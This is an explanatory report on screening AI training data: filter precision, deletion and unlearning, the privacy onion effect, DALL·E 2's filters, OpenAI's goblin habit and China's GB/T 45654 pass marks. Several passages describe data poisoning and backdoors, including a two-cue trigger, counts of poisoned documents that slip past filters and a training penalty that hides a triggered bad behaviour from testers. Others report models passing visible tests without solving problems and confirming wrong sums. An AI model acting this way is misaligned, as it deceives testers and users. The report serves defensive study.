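# Removing, rewriting or keeping flagged data to cure a model's vulnerability, and checking that the cure worked

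## What screening reports, what can be done with flagged data, and how a risk can move

Data screening means checking the material that shapes an AI model for content or effects the developer does not want. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that material is mostly text. Developers look for private addresses, abuse, weapons instructions and poisoned data, which consists of examples somebody planted to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Screening flags some of the text as suspect, rightly or wrongly, and the developer must then decide whether to delete, rewrite, relabel or keep it, or to leave it alone and change the model instead. Checking whether that choice worked is usually harder, because the model can pass the test that revealed a failure and still fail in situations nobody tested.

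### Kinds of data and kinds of result

A language model receives data at three stages. It first learns from pretraining data, a large body of general text that often contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on instruction data, a much smaller set of requests paired with answers, so that it responds usefully. Prompt data is everything the model receives while in use: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and any documents the software fetches.

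*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups the known dangers by the stage at which the data is used. Poisoning as little as 0.1% of the pretraining data can have effects that outlast extensive fine-tuning, and models can also reproduce personal information from that data. Malicious examples in instruction data can create a backdoor, which makes the model produce unsafe content whenever it meets a certain cue, called the trigger. Prompt data doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so a developer can fix a bad system prompt in minutes, whereas undoing a bad paragraph of pretraining text may mean training again.

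Most screening tools grade single items. A word list flags any document that contains a listed term. A classifier, a small model trained to recognise a category, gives each item a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Other checks estimate the rate of bad documents in a source, such as a website or a data vendor. Someone samples documents from the source, counts the bad ones, and accepts or rejects the lot. A developer can also start with a model that misbehaves and search for the training examples responsible. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this data attribution in *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden tampering with AI systems. They list finding the examples behind a known bad behaviour as an open problem, but expect it to be easier than filtering for poison in general, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours worth searching for.

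In practice, developers mostly filter items. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) covers 55 technical reports and papers on language models and sorts their methods for removing harmful pretraining text into eight strategies. Wang and colleagues describe the usual combination as blocking web addresses, applying word lists and classifiers, and removing duplicate text.

### Recall, false positives and precision

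Recall is the share of bad items that a detector catches. The false positive rate is the share of good items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and it depends on the other two rates and on how rare bad items are. If bad items are very rare, precision can be low even when recall is high and the false positive rate is low.

Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 247 or 248 of the poisoned documents and misses two or three. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,750 good ones, which comes to just under 100,000. The precision is therefore

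247.5 ÷ (247.5 + 99,997.5) ≈ 0.25%

so that about one flag in four hundred is right. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, still leaves some 1,000 good documents among the flags and a precision of only about 20%.

The harm from these false flags depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the collection, which probably wouldn't visibly damage a model as long as the false flags were spread evenly across subjects. Having a person read each one, at a minute apiece, would take more than 1,600 hours.

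The two or three missed documents may well be harmless, but an attacker can plan around the detector. Experiments suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor in models of quite different sizes, so an attacker who expects 99% recall can plant 25,000 and expect 250 to get through. Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with 100 trillion tokens of training text. Against a filter with 99.9% recall, the attacker needs about 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the text. At 99% recall, 29 million would be enough. The calculation leaves out false positives, which they expect would make a real developer lose a good deal of benign text. It also assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to get through, though they point out elsewhere that attackers can write poison specifically to evade a filter.

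A developer can measure a filter's recall only on bad items it already knows about. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-malicious samples and seeing whether the filters still catch them, as a check against tampering with the filters. This would also give a rough measure of recall, but filters that catch the planted samples may still miss kinds of poison that nobody thought to plant.

There is little evidence on how precise filters are with ordinary web text, and what exists is not encouraging. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and asked two linguistics students whether they would remove the text in a sample of 500. These annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The remaining 11.5% is not a reliable estimate of the filters'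 general precision, because there were only two annotators and the researchers deliberately over-sampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters may also have missed some harmful text. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, a guardrail (a model that checks prompts and outputs during use) marked 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, categories that three of the filters cover. It is unclear whether these were real misses, since the annotators would also have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

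### Choosing an action

The default is to delete only the flagged item. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates, then using automated filters to detect, remove or redact content such as sexual material and personal data, and later doing separate safety training. Dropping a whole source is less selective, but it makes sense when a high proportion of its items are bad or an attacker may control it, because it also removes items the detector missed.

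A developer who wants to keep flagged content has less drastic options than removing it. Rewriting replaces the harmful part and preserves the rest, and can be as minor as redacting a phone number. Relabelling keeps the text but corrects what accompanies it, such as a wrong answer or a missing warning tag. Re-prompting changes the instruction attached to a training example, so that the model learns the bad behaviour as a response to a particular request rather than as its normal behaviour. Keeping the item unchanged can also be right, either because the flag was wrong or because the model needs the material to recognise the harm.

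In counterbalancing, the developer adds other examples, or gives existing ones more weight, to offset the effect of the flagged data (or their removal) on the proportions of the data mix. The developer can also leave the data unchanged and act on the model, by giving it further safety training, changing the system prompt or monitoring what the model does. Banerjee and Aarne argue for monitoring, which they call AI control, because nobody may ever be certain that a model is clean.

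The choice among these depends mainly on whether the model has already been trained. Before training, deletion is easy, and a developer can tolerate deleting too much. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 account of how the company filtered pictures for its image generator, explains that a developer can always teach a model something new later by fine-tuning it on more data, but making it forget is much harder. OpenAI therefore set its filters for high recall and accepted the false positives.

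Deleting a record from the dataset after training does not change the trained model. The developer must either retrain without the record or use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without the record. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests under European anonymisation guidelines, points out that after unlearning, somebody has to show by a test that the record's influence is gone.

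Retraining without the deleted records avoids the question of whether they still influence the model, but it can take a great deal of computation. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes SISA, an exact method that takes less. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines the results. After a deletion, the developer retrains only the models whose shards held the deleted records. This has to be set up before the first training run.

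How a developer should handle a flagged item depends on both the certainty of the flag and the value of the item. If the flag is doubtful but the text is worthless, the developer can delete it. A page of medical advice with a doubtful flag deserves a second look or a rewrite, and a better detector becomes more worthwhile as the number of such pages grows.

A company that keeps its weights private can monitor outputs and revise the system prompt, but anyone who downloads a model can discard both protections and train it further. Changes to the training data are harder to remove, though perhaps not hard enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of filtering can be undone at relatively low cost in models trained on protein sequences. The weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code were withheld for that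 reason, and the paper argues for controls on access to models and data. The result may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text, but it is a reason not to assume that filtering will keep an open model safe after release.

### Ways a risk can move

A repair moves a risk when the tested failure disappears but the risk remains in other prompts, in other data, at another stage of training or for other people.

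The risk can come to depend on a trigger, so that the model passes the ordinary test and misbehaves only when some cue appears. In conditional misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on bad examples behaves well until a prompt resembles those examples. Attackers can also create such triggers deliberately. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, one of them a string that testers inside the company would be unlikely to type, such as the name of a specific customer.

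A risk can also surface at a later stage of training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned language models on text containing email addresses and checked at intervals which addresses they could extract. They could not extract some addresses at the first check after the model trained on them, but could do so later, once it had trained on other text with similar names. They found 177 such cases. When they removed the text with similar names and repeated that stretch of training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing. A clean test after pretraining is therefore weak evidence about the model that users eventually get, and Borkar and colleagues conclude that a privacy audit should cover everything the model has ever trained on.

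Removing flagged data to repair a model can disadvantage some groups of people. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, a word list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people more often, and the ratio between the two rates ranged from 1.5 to 1.8 across these four systems. (These are rates among sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they overstate how much of the whole web would be removed.) A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern, flagging 3.5% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The audit measured flags, not what a model trained on the remaining text would write, but a developer who deletes everything such a word list flags will train the model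 on proportionally less text about some groups than the web contains.

A risk can also pass to other records in the same dataset, which is perhaps the least intuitive case. The classic demonstration, from 2022, uses images.

### The privacy onion effect

In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, since being in a hospital's dataset suggests that someone was a patient there. The most exposed examples tend to be outliers, odd or mislabelled items that the model more or less memorises, and the obvious fix is to find and remove them.

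In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of removing the most exposed training data. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small labelled pictures. For each picture, they compared models that had trained on it with models that had not, and measured how often the attack correctly guessed which were which. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed pictures and repeated the procedure on the other 45,000.

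The attack, set to wrongly name only 0.01% of outsiders as members, identified 1.5% of the true members in the full dataset. It identified only 0.1% among the 45,000 safer pictures, so deleting the exposed ones should have improved privacy about fifteenfold. After the actual deletion and retraining, it identified 0.6%, an improvement of roughly a factor of two, because some pictures that had been safe became exposed.

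Carlini and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for this. Measurement noise was not the cause, because two independent sets of models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures. The smaller dataset was not the cause either, because deleting 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest, left the attack about as strong as before. Removing duplicates first did not eliminate the effect. The researchers think exposure is relative. An extreme outlier masks less extreme ones near it, and once it is deleted, they become the outliers. The masking is quite local. For ten pictures whose exposure had risen sharply, deleting just 25 well-chosen neighbours produced more than half of the increase seen after deleting all 5,000.

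Removing one person's data may expose someone else, which is a problem for laws that let people withdraw their data. People who learn that a model exposes them are the most likely to ask for removal. Carlini and colleagues outline an attack in which someone gets selected records deleted to expose a chosen target. They also conclude that a privacy test holds only for the exact dataset used to train the tested model, so someone it found to be safe may become exposed after other people's data is removed.

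Later work has found much the same in language models. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text containing email addresses and extracted some of them with 25,000 fixed prompts. When they deleted those addresses from the text and fine-tuned again, the same prompts extracted new ones. It took four rounds before the prompts extracted nothing more, and the researchers caution that other prompts might still have worked. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, which differs from the result with pictures. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer new addresses in every trial.

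Fu and colleagues studied whole datasets instead of single records. After deletion and retraining on CIFAR-10, a standard attack correctly identified 91% of the remaining pictures as members, up from 80%. This is recall, which doesn't measure whether the attack also mislabelled more non-members as members.

There is less agreement on what to do instead. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anything short of training with formal guarantees will work. The usual guarantee is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the model but typically makes the model less accurate. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* mentions a compromise that keeps the exposed records, gives them less weight in training and adds noise to every training step. Its proponents report a clear drop in risk without a significant loss of accuracy, but their results cover only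 one benchmark and one attack.

### The image filters of DALL·E 2

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, an image generator, on hundreds of millions of captioned images, and wanted to keep graphic violence and sexual content out of the training set. For each category, it first trained a classifier on a few hundred positive and negative examples, then improved it with human labels on difficult cases and ran it on the whole dataset at a cautious threshold. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content rules.

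To check the result, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended. But when given the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the unfiltered copy drew more men than women. OpenAI suspected that the dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. Word counts from the captions were consistent with this, as filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%.

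The correction left the filters in place and changed how much each remaining picture counted. In OpenAI's example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filters remove 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two cats then remain for every dog, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real pictures, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate the probability that a picture came from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one. A picture's weight is that probability divided by the probability that it came from the filtered set, so a picture with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. The company deliberately kept this classifier weak because a strong one might have relearned the filter.

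The weights reduced the drop in the frequency of "woman" to 1% and made "man" 1% more frequent than in the unfiltered data. On the prompts that had shown the problem, a model fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the model trained on unfiltered data. OpenAI calls the word count a proxy, which is fair. The weights were meant only to undo the bias that filtering had added, so the tilt towards male chief executives in the original pictures remained.

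The same account describes another deletion, which went more smoothly. Earlier versions of the model sometimes reproduced training pictures, nearly always ones with many near-copies in the dataset. OpenAI removed the near-copies, almost a quarter of the data, and then found no reproduced pictures in a search using 50,000 prompts. Human evaluators slightly preferred the new model. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments, Carlini and colleagues found that duplicates protect one another from membership inference, and that removing them made some pictures far easier to identify as training data. A deduplicated model can apparently pass a test for copying and still be more vulnerable to membership inference on some pictures. OpenAI's account covers only copying.

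For its next model, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and used narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The change gave the company more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women. Much of the protection now lay outside the training data, in word blocklists, classifiers that checked prompts and finished images, and ChatGPT, which rewrote users' requests before the image model received them. In early trials, people in the generated pictures tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI addressed this by tuning ChatGPT to ask for a wider range of people when it rewrote requests.

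## OpenAI's goblin habit, traced through rewards, training data and prompts

In late 2025, OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins more and more often, usually as metaphors in answers about something else. Users reported phrases such as "brutal little goblin of a dynamic" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company found the habit, traced it to its own training and tried to remove it. The habit was mostly harmless, but the account covers a repair from the first complaint onwards, including a model for which the repair came too late.

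### From a complaint about tone to a count of words

The first complaints came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users found the model oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

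Goblin mentions jumped again with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the system prompt for the "Nerdy" one described a playful mentor who undercuts pretension with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Mentions under that personality had risen about fortyfold (3,881%) since GPT-5.2, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*.

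OpenAI reasoned that if the goblin habit had come from an internet trend, it would have spread more evenly. The Nerdy prompt partly explained the playful style, but a third of the goblin mentions came from responses that didn't use the prompt.

### The reward behind the habit

OpenAI suspected that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. The company used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The task had to be the same because some questions, such as those about fantasy games, will produce goblins anyway.

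The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. A reward unaffected by those words would have done so in roughly half.

This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked mentions during training, both with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion. The reward applied only when the prompt was present, so the company concluded that the model had carried the style into other situations. An equal relative rise can still leave the two rates far apart. For example, mentions would rise tenfold in both cases if they went from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it.

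The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the habit is good but circumstantial, because OpenAI reports no matched model trained without that reward. For DALL·E 2, it had trained matched models on filtered and unfiltered data. OpenAI also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, so the reward may have amplified an existing tendency.

### The loop through fine-tuning data

Developers often reuse a model's own answers as instruction data, and OpenAI thinks this made the habit worse. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often during training. Some of those answers then became fine-tuning examples, which made the model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the instruction data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons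 had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A controlled experiment gives this explanation some support. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ordinary requests with answers that always mentioned a goblin. In one example, the user asks for the time in Perth, and the assistant shares some ancient goblin wisdom before answering. They varied the system prompt used in training, then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and under others.

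When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The two models mentioned goblins in 56% and 60% of answers under the training prompt, and in 39% and 51% under the others. The habit spread much less after training under persona prompts, which ask the model to play a particular character. Goblins then appeared in 64% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts.

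That result seems at odds with OpenAI's, since the habit spread beyond Nerdy, which was also a persona prompt. But the researchers also ran the training in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under a persona. The first stage alone produced goblins in 46% of answers under other prompts, and adding the persona stage raised this to 68%. So persona training spread the habit considerably in a model that had already learned it without a persona, but barely in a fresh one.

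Reused answers could have had the same effect at OpenAI if they entered the instruction data without the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied them. The comparison is also inexact because the small models learned from written examples, while OpenAI's model first learned the habit through rewards.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a more harmful behaviour, writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Under other prompts, the models did this in 27% of answers after persona training alone and in 71% when the earlier stage was added.

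### What each repair reached

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Retiring a personality removes a system prompt but doesn't change the model's weights. The drop therefore shows that fewer people were using the prompt that brought out the most goblins, and is little evidence that the model had become less inclined to mention them.

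OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing creature words. Both measures addressed causes of the habit, and both were probably needed. The next model could still have learned the habit from old answers in the instruction data after the reward was gone, while filtering alone would have left the reward in place to produce more goblin references for the next round.

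GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses excluded from the comparison. This is the clearest sign that retiring the personality had not cured the habit. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 also trained with the Nerdy reward, so the increase can't be attributed to the instruction data alone.

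Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins. OpenAI responded by adding a line to the developer prompt, the standing instructions that Codex gives the model. The line forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. It appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Ars Technica, as quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026). The public learned of the instruction because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version.

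### What a word filter misses

A filter for creature words can remove good examples, such as an answer about feeding pigeons. OpenAI checked for this problem and found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a filter on that word would have removed mostly good examples. OpenAI does not report how often the other creature words were used legitimately or how much data it removed.

The filter can also miss the same habit expressed in other words. Mother Jones lists the phrase "tragic little digital swamp creature", which contains none of the six creatures OpenAI named as tics. The filter might still catch it if "creature" was on the list, but the same joke works with other words, such as "gnome". Users had first complained about overfamiliarity, which doesn't depend on mentioning animals. If OpenAI removed the goblins from the examples but left the tone, a later model could learn that tone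 and express it with other metaphors. The number of goblins would then fall to normal even though answers were still overfamiliar. To detect this, people or a judging model would have to rate whole answers for unwanted whimsy.

Some effects of the training may not show up in the model's style. In one two-stage experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it under persona prompts to praise users who got a sum right. They tested whether it would also confirm wrong sums. A model trained without the goblin stage confirmed them 20.7 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under others. With the goblin stage, the gap was 7.4 points, so the second habit was less confined to its prompt. The size of this effect varied between pairs of behaviours, but it suggests that a developer could remove every goblin from the later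 training data and still have a model in which other habits spread more easily.

The same researchers tried a repair that needs no word list. While training the model under one prompt, they penalised it for departing from its original answers when there was no system prompt. The goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5% in one model and from 51% to 6% in the other, with no drop under the training prompt. This would suit a developer who wants goblins only in a Nerdy personality. But it does not remove the habit, and it can make a dangerous habit harder to find. The researchers also trained a model to give bad answers when its system prompt contained a certain number. After ordinary training, it gave bad answers 57% of the time with the number and 49% without it. With the penalty, the figures were 69% and 3%, so a tester who didn't know the number would have seen few bad answers.

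### Suppressing the habit by prompt

A prompt can suppress a behaviour that a model has learned, but the tendency stays in the weights and may still affect its output. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a model they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Without a system prompt, it accepted all of them. With a prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model, given the same prompt, accepted none. Editing a prompt can remove the cause only when the prompt is at fault, as it was with xAI's chatbot Grok.

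Users can easily undo the suppression without retraining the model, and OpenAI's account of the goblins includes a command for doing so. The command reads the GPT-5.5 instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins" and starts Codex with what is left. OpenAI could offer this because the behaviour was harmless, but a developer who relied on such a line to suppress something dangerous would lose that protection once users could edit it. The line also protects only the product that contains it, and OpenAI mentions adding it only for Codex.

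It is hard to test whether a model has the habit. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, describes about an hour of putting short questions to models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with and without the Codex prompt. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin, with or without the prompt. Asked through OpenAI's API for a creature beginning with G, it chose a giraffe every time, and five tries in the ChatGPT app produced three gorillas, a giraffe and a gecko. The post presents such results as evidence against a cause in training, but OpenAI's figures indicate the opposite.

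The test was probably too small and too unlike normal use. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. All the questions were single turns with reasoning set to high, but *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) reports that the comparison site Arena found the increase in creature words especially noticeable outside high-thinking mode. After one commenter on the LessWrong post asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour and told it that the goblins were welcome, goblins and tiny hats appeared every other turn.

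According to the post, when asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" in all ten trials with no system prompt and "good" in all ten with the Codex prompt. The Codex prompt is long, so the goblin line may not have caused the change, but a developer who checks only whether an instruction suppresses the behavior it targets would miss a change like this.

### Whether later models lost the habit

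As of October 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have said whether models trained after the filtering, in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations, still have the habit. In April, the company said that it had removed the reward and filtered the data, and that these changes make goblins less likely to appear where they don't belong. It gave no count of goblin mentions for a model trained after both changes. To show that the repair worked, OpenAI would need to publish a count from ordinary conversations without the anti-goblin line, and another with the old Nerdy prompt restored.

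## China's national standard and its pass marks for training data

OpenAI decided for itself which creature words to filter out of its training data, but developers of public AI services in China have a national standard that sets numerical limits for such decisions, including how much bad content a source may contain before the developer must drop it. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is better known as GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued it jointly in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft it, so large developers probably thought they could meet its limits.

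### Legal standing and scope

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the sales catalogue page *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as one, so a developer doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI require some providers to file their services with the local cyberspace authority before offering them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), this applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and 48 new ones completed the process in January and February 2026. Authorities may take down public services that haven't filed, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The standard is aimed mainly at the services that must file, and one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process, so their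 developers have good reason to follow it.

The numbers in the standard differ in force. The 5% limit on bad content in a source and the 90% pass mark for a model's answers are in the main text, while the checks on filtered training data are in an appendix of reference methods. However, nearly the same checks are in the main text of a companion standard that took effect on the same day, GB/T 45652, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025).

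### The 31 risks

The standard defines bad content by listing 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter only for sensitive services such as medical information. The limits on training data cover the other 29, which the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy information", while tests of the model's answers cover all 31.

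The standard's list mixes safety with censorship, which affects what counts as a false positive. A historian would call flagging an accurate article about the Tiananmen Square massacre a mistake, but a Chinese official would probably call it correct. Chinese developers do encounter such articles. Woo (2025) reports in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a Wall Street Journal article, that companies train on foreign websites such as Wikipedia to stay competitive, and sometimes filter them using sensitive keywords and a blacklist of pages. A high pass rate therefore means that the data complies with this particular list.

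### From a flag to a decision

The standard's broadest rule accepts or rejects whole sources of data. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample and must not collect from that source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. After collection, the developer samples again and must not train on any data from a source that exceeds the 5% limit.

The standard doesn't set a sample size, and a small sample makes it more likely that a bad source will pass. If 8% of a website's pages are bad and the developer checks 100 of them, the developer has about an 18% chance of finding five or fewer bad pages and accepting the site. With a sample of 1,000 pages, the chance of accepting it is well under one in a thousand. An assessor who later reviews the decision looks at no fewer than 10% of the developer's records on sources. Those records would show the result of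 the developer's check, but the assessor wouldn't necessarily sample the source again.

A source can be a web domain, a data vendor or an open-source dataset, so whether a site is rejected can also depend on how the developer obtains it. A developer who crawls a site where half the pages are bad must reject it, but the same site could enter as part of a large open dataset in which only 4% of the content is bad. The developer would then have to rely on filtering to remove the bad pages.

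The standard requires developers to filter all training data. The suggested methods are keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. The reference appendix describes a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each "core values" risk and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so the developer chooses how to distribute the rest.

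The rule for annotated data, which people or programs label for use in training, depends on the data's purpose. If the data teaches the model a skill, someone must check a sample of each batch by hand. Annotators redo an inaccurate batch, and the developer discards any batch in which the check finds illegal or unhealthy content, with no 5% allowance. This is sensible because instruction datasets are small and a developer can replace a batch easily, but a sample can miss the bad content. A reviewer who reads 50 items from a batch of 1,000 with ten bad ones will miss all ten about 60% of the time. If the data is meant to make the model safer, a reviewer must approve every item.

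The standard also requires developers to inspect trained models regularly for backdoors and promptly deal with any they find, for instance by fine-tuning or unlearning. An assessor checks that the developer has a method and keeps records of inspections and repairs, but the standard doesn't describe how to test whether a repaired model still responds to the backdoor's trigger.

Developers must also scan what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. The standard lets the provider decide how many offences lead to suspension. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, had given the limit as three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

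### What the pass marks allow

The reference appendix describes how an assessor can test the filtered data and the finished model. The last column shows how many failures each pass mark allows.

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% free of listed risks | 160 in 4,000 |
| Training data, by machine | 10% of each type | 98% free of listed risks | 20,000 per million checked |
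| Model's answers, by hand and by machine | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of listed risks | 100 in 1,000 |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

For ordinary bad content, 4,000 items is a good sample size. If 3% of a dataset is bad, the sample will contain about 120 bad items and the dataset will almost certainly pass. If exactly 4% is bad, it will pass about half the time. If 5% is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad items and the chance of passing is only about 0.2%. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so the same few weeks of reading can test ten million documents or ten billion, provided the sample is random and the readers can recognise bad content.

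A collection of 10 million documents could pass with 4% bad content, which is 400,000 documents. The model would train on these alongside 9.6 million acceptable documents, and later safety training could counteract some of the bad documents' influence.

The machine check is larger but depends more on the detector. Developers may use keywords and classifiers both to filter the data and to check it afterwards, and the standard doesn't require them to use different ones. Data that has passed a filter will pass the same filter again. A new detector avoids this problem but produces its own false positives. If it flags 1% of good items, these use up half of the 2% allowance, and if it flags 3%, a clean dataset will fail.

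None of the checks on training data penalises a developer for deleting too much, and a developer can raise the pass rate by filtering with a longer word list. Data could pass at 96% or even 100% after a word list like the one Stranisci and colleagues audited had removed much of its text about transgender people. Someone would have to examine the deleted text to find the loss.

The rule for personal information is much stricter. An assessor samples at least 4,000 items from the training data, and the dataset fails if even one of them contains personal information without the person's consent or another legal basis. Even if only one item in a thousand lacked a legal basis, the dataset would pass less than 2% of the time. A large collection of web pages therefore seems unlikely to pass unless the assessor interprets the other legal bases generously.

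### Why a few planted documents can pass

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents, which experiments suggest can be enough for a backdoor, in a collection of 10 million. A random sample of 4,000 contains 0.1 of them on average, and the probability that it contains none is

(1 − 250 ÷ 10,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.905

so the hand check misses them entirely about nine times in ten. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the assessor would need to sample about 120,000 documents, which would take 2,000 hours at a minute each.

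A larger sample wouldn't make the pass mark useful, though. If the 4,000 documents did include a planted one and the reader recognised it, it would count as one of the 160 allowed failures. The machine check covers a million documents, so it would almost certainly include some of the poisoned ones, about 25 on average. But even if the detector caught all 25, they would make up only 0.0025% of the sample, and the standard allows 2%. For planted documents alone to make the dataset fail the hand check, the attacker would have to plant around 400,000.

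The planted documents may not count as failures under the standard, which classifies text by its content. An attacker can write poisoned documents that contain no pornography, discrimination or political offence, and a detector for the 29 risks would have nothing to flag in them.

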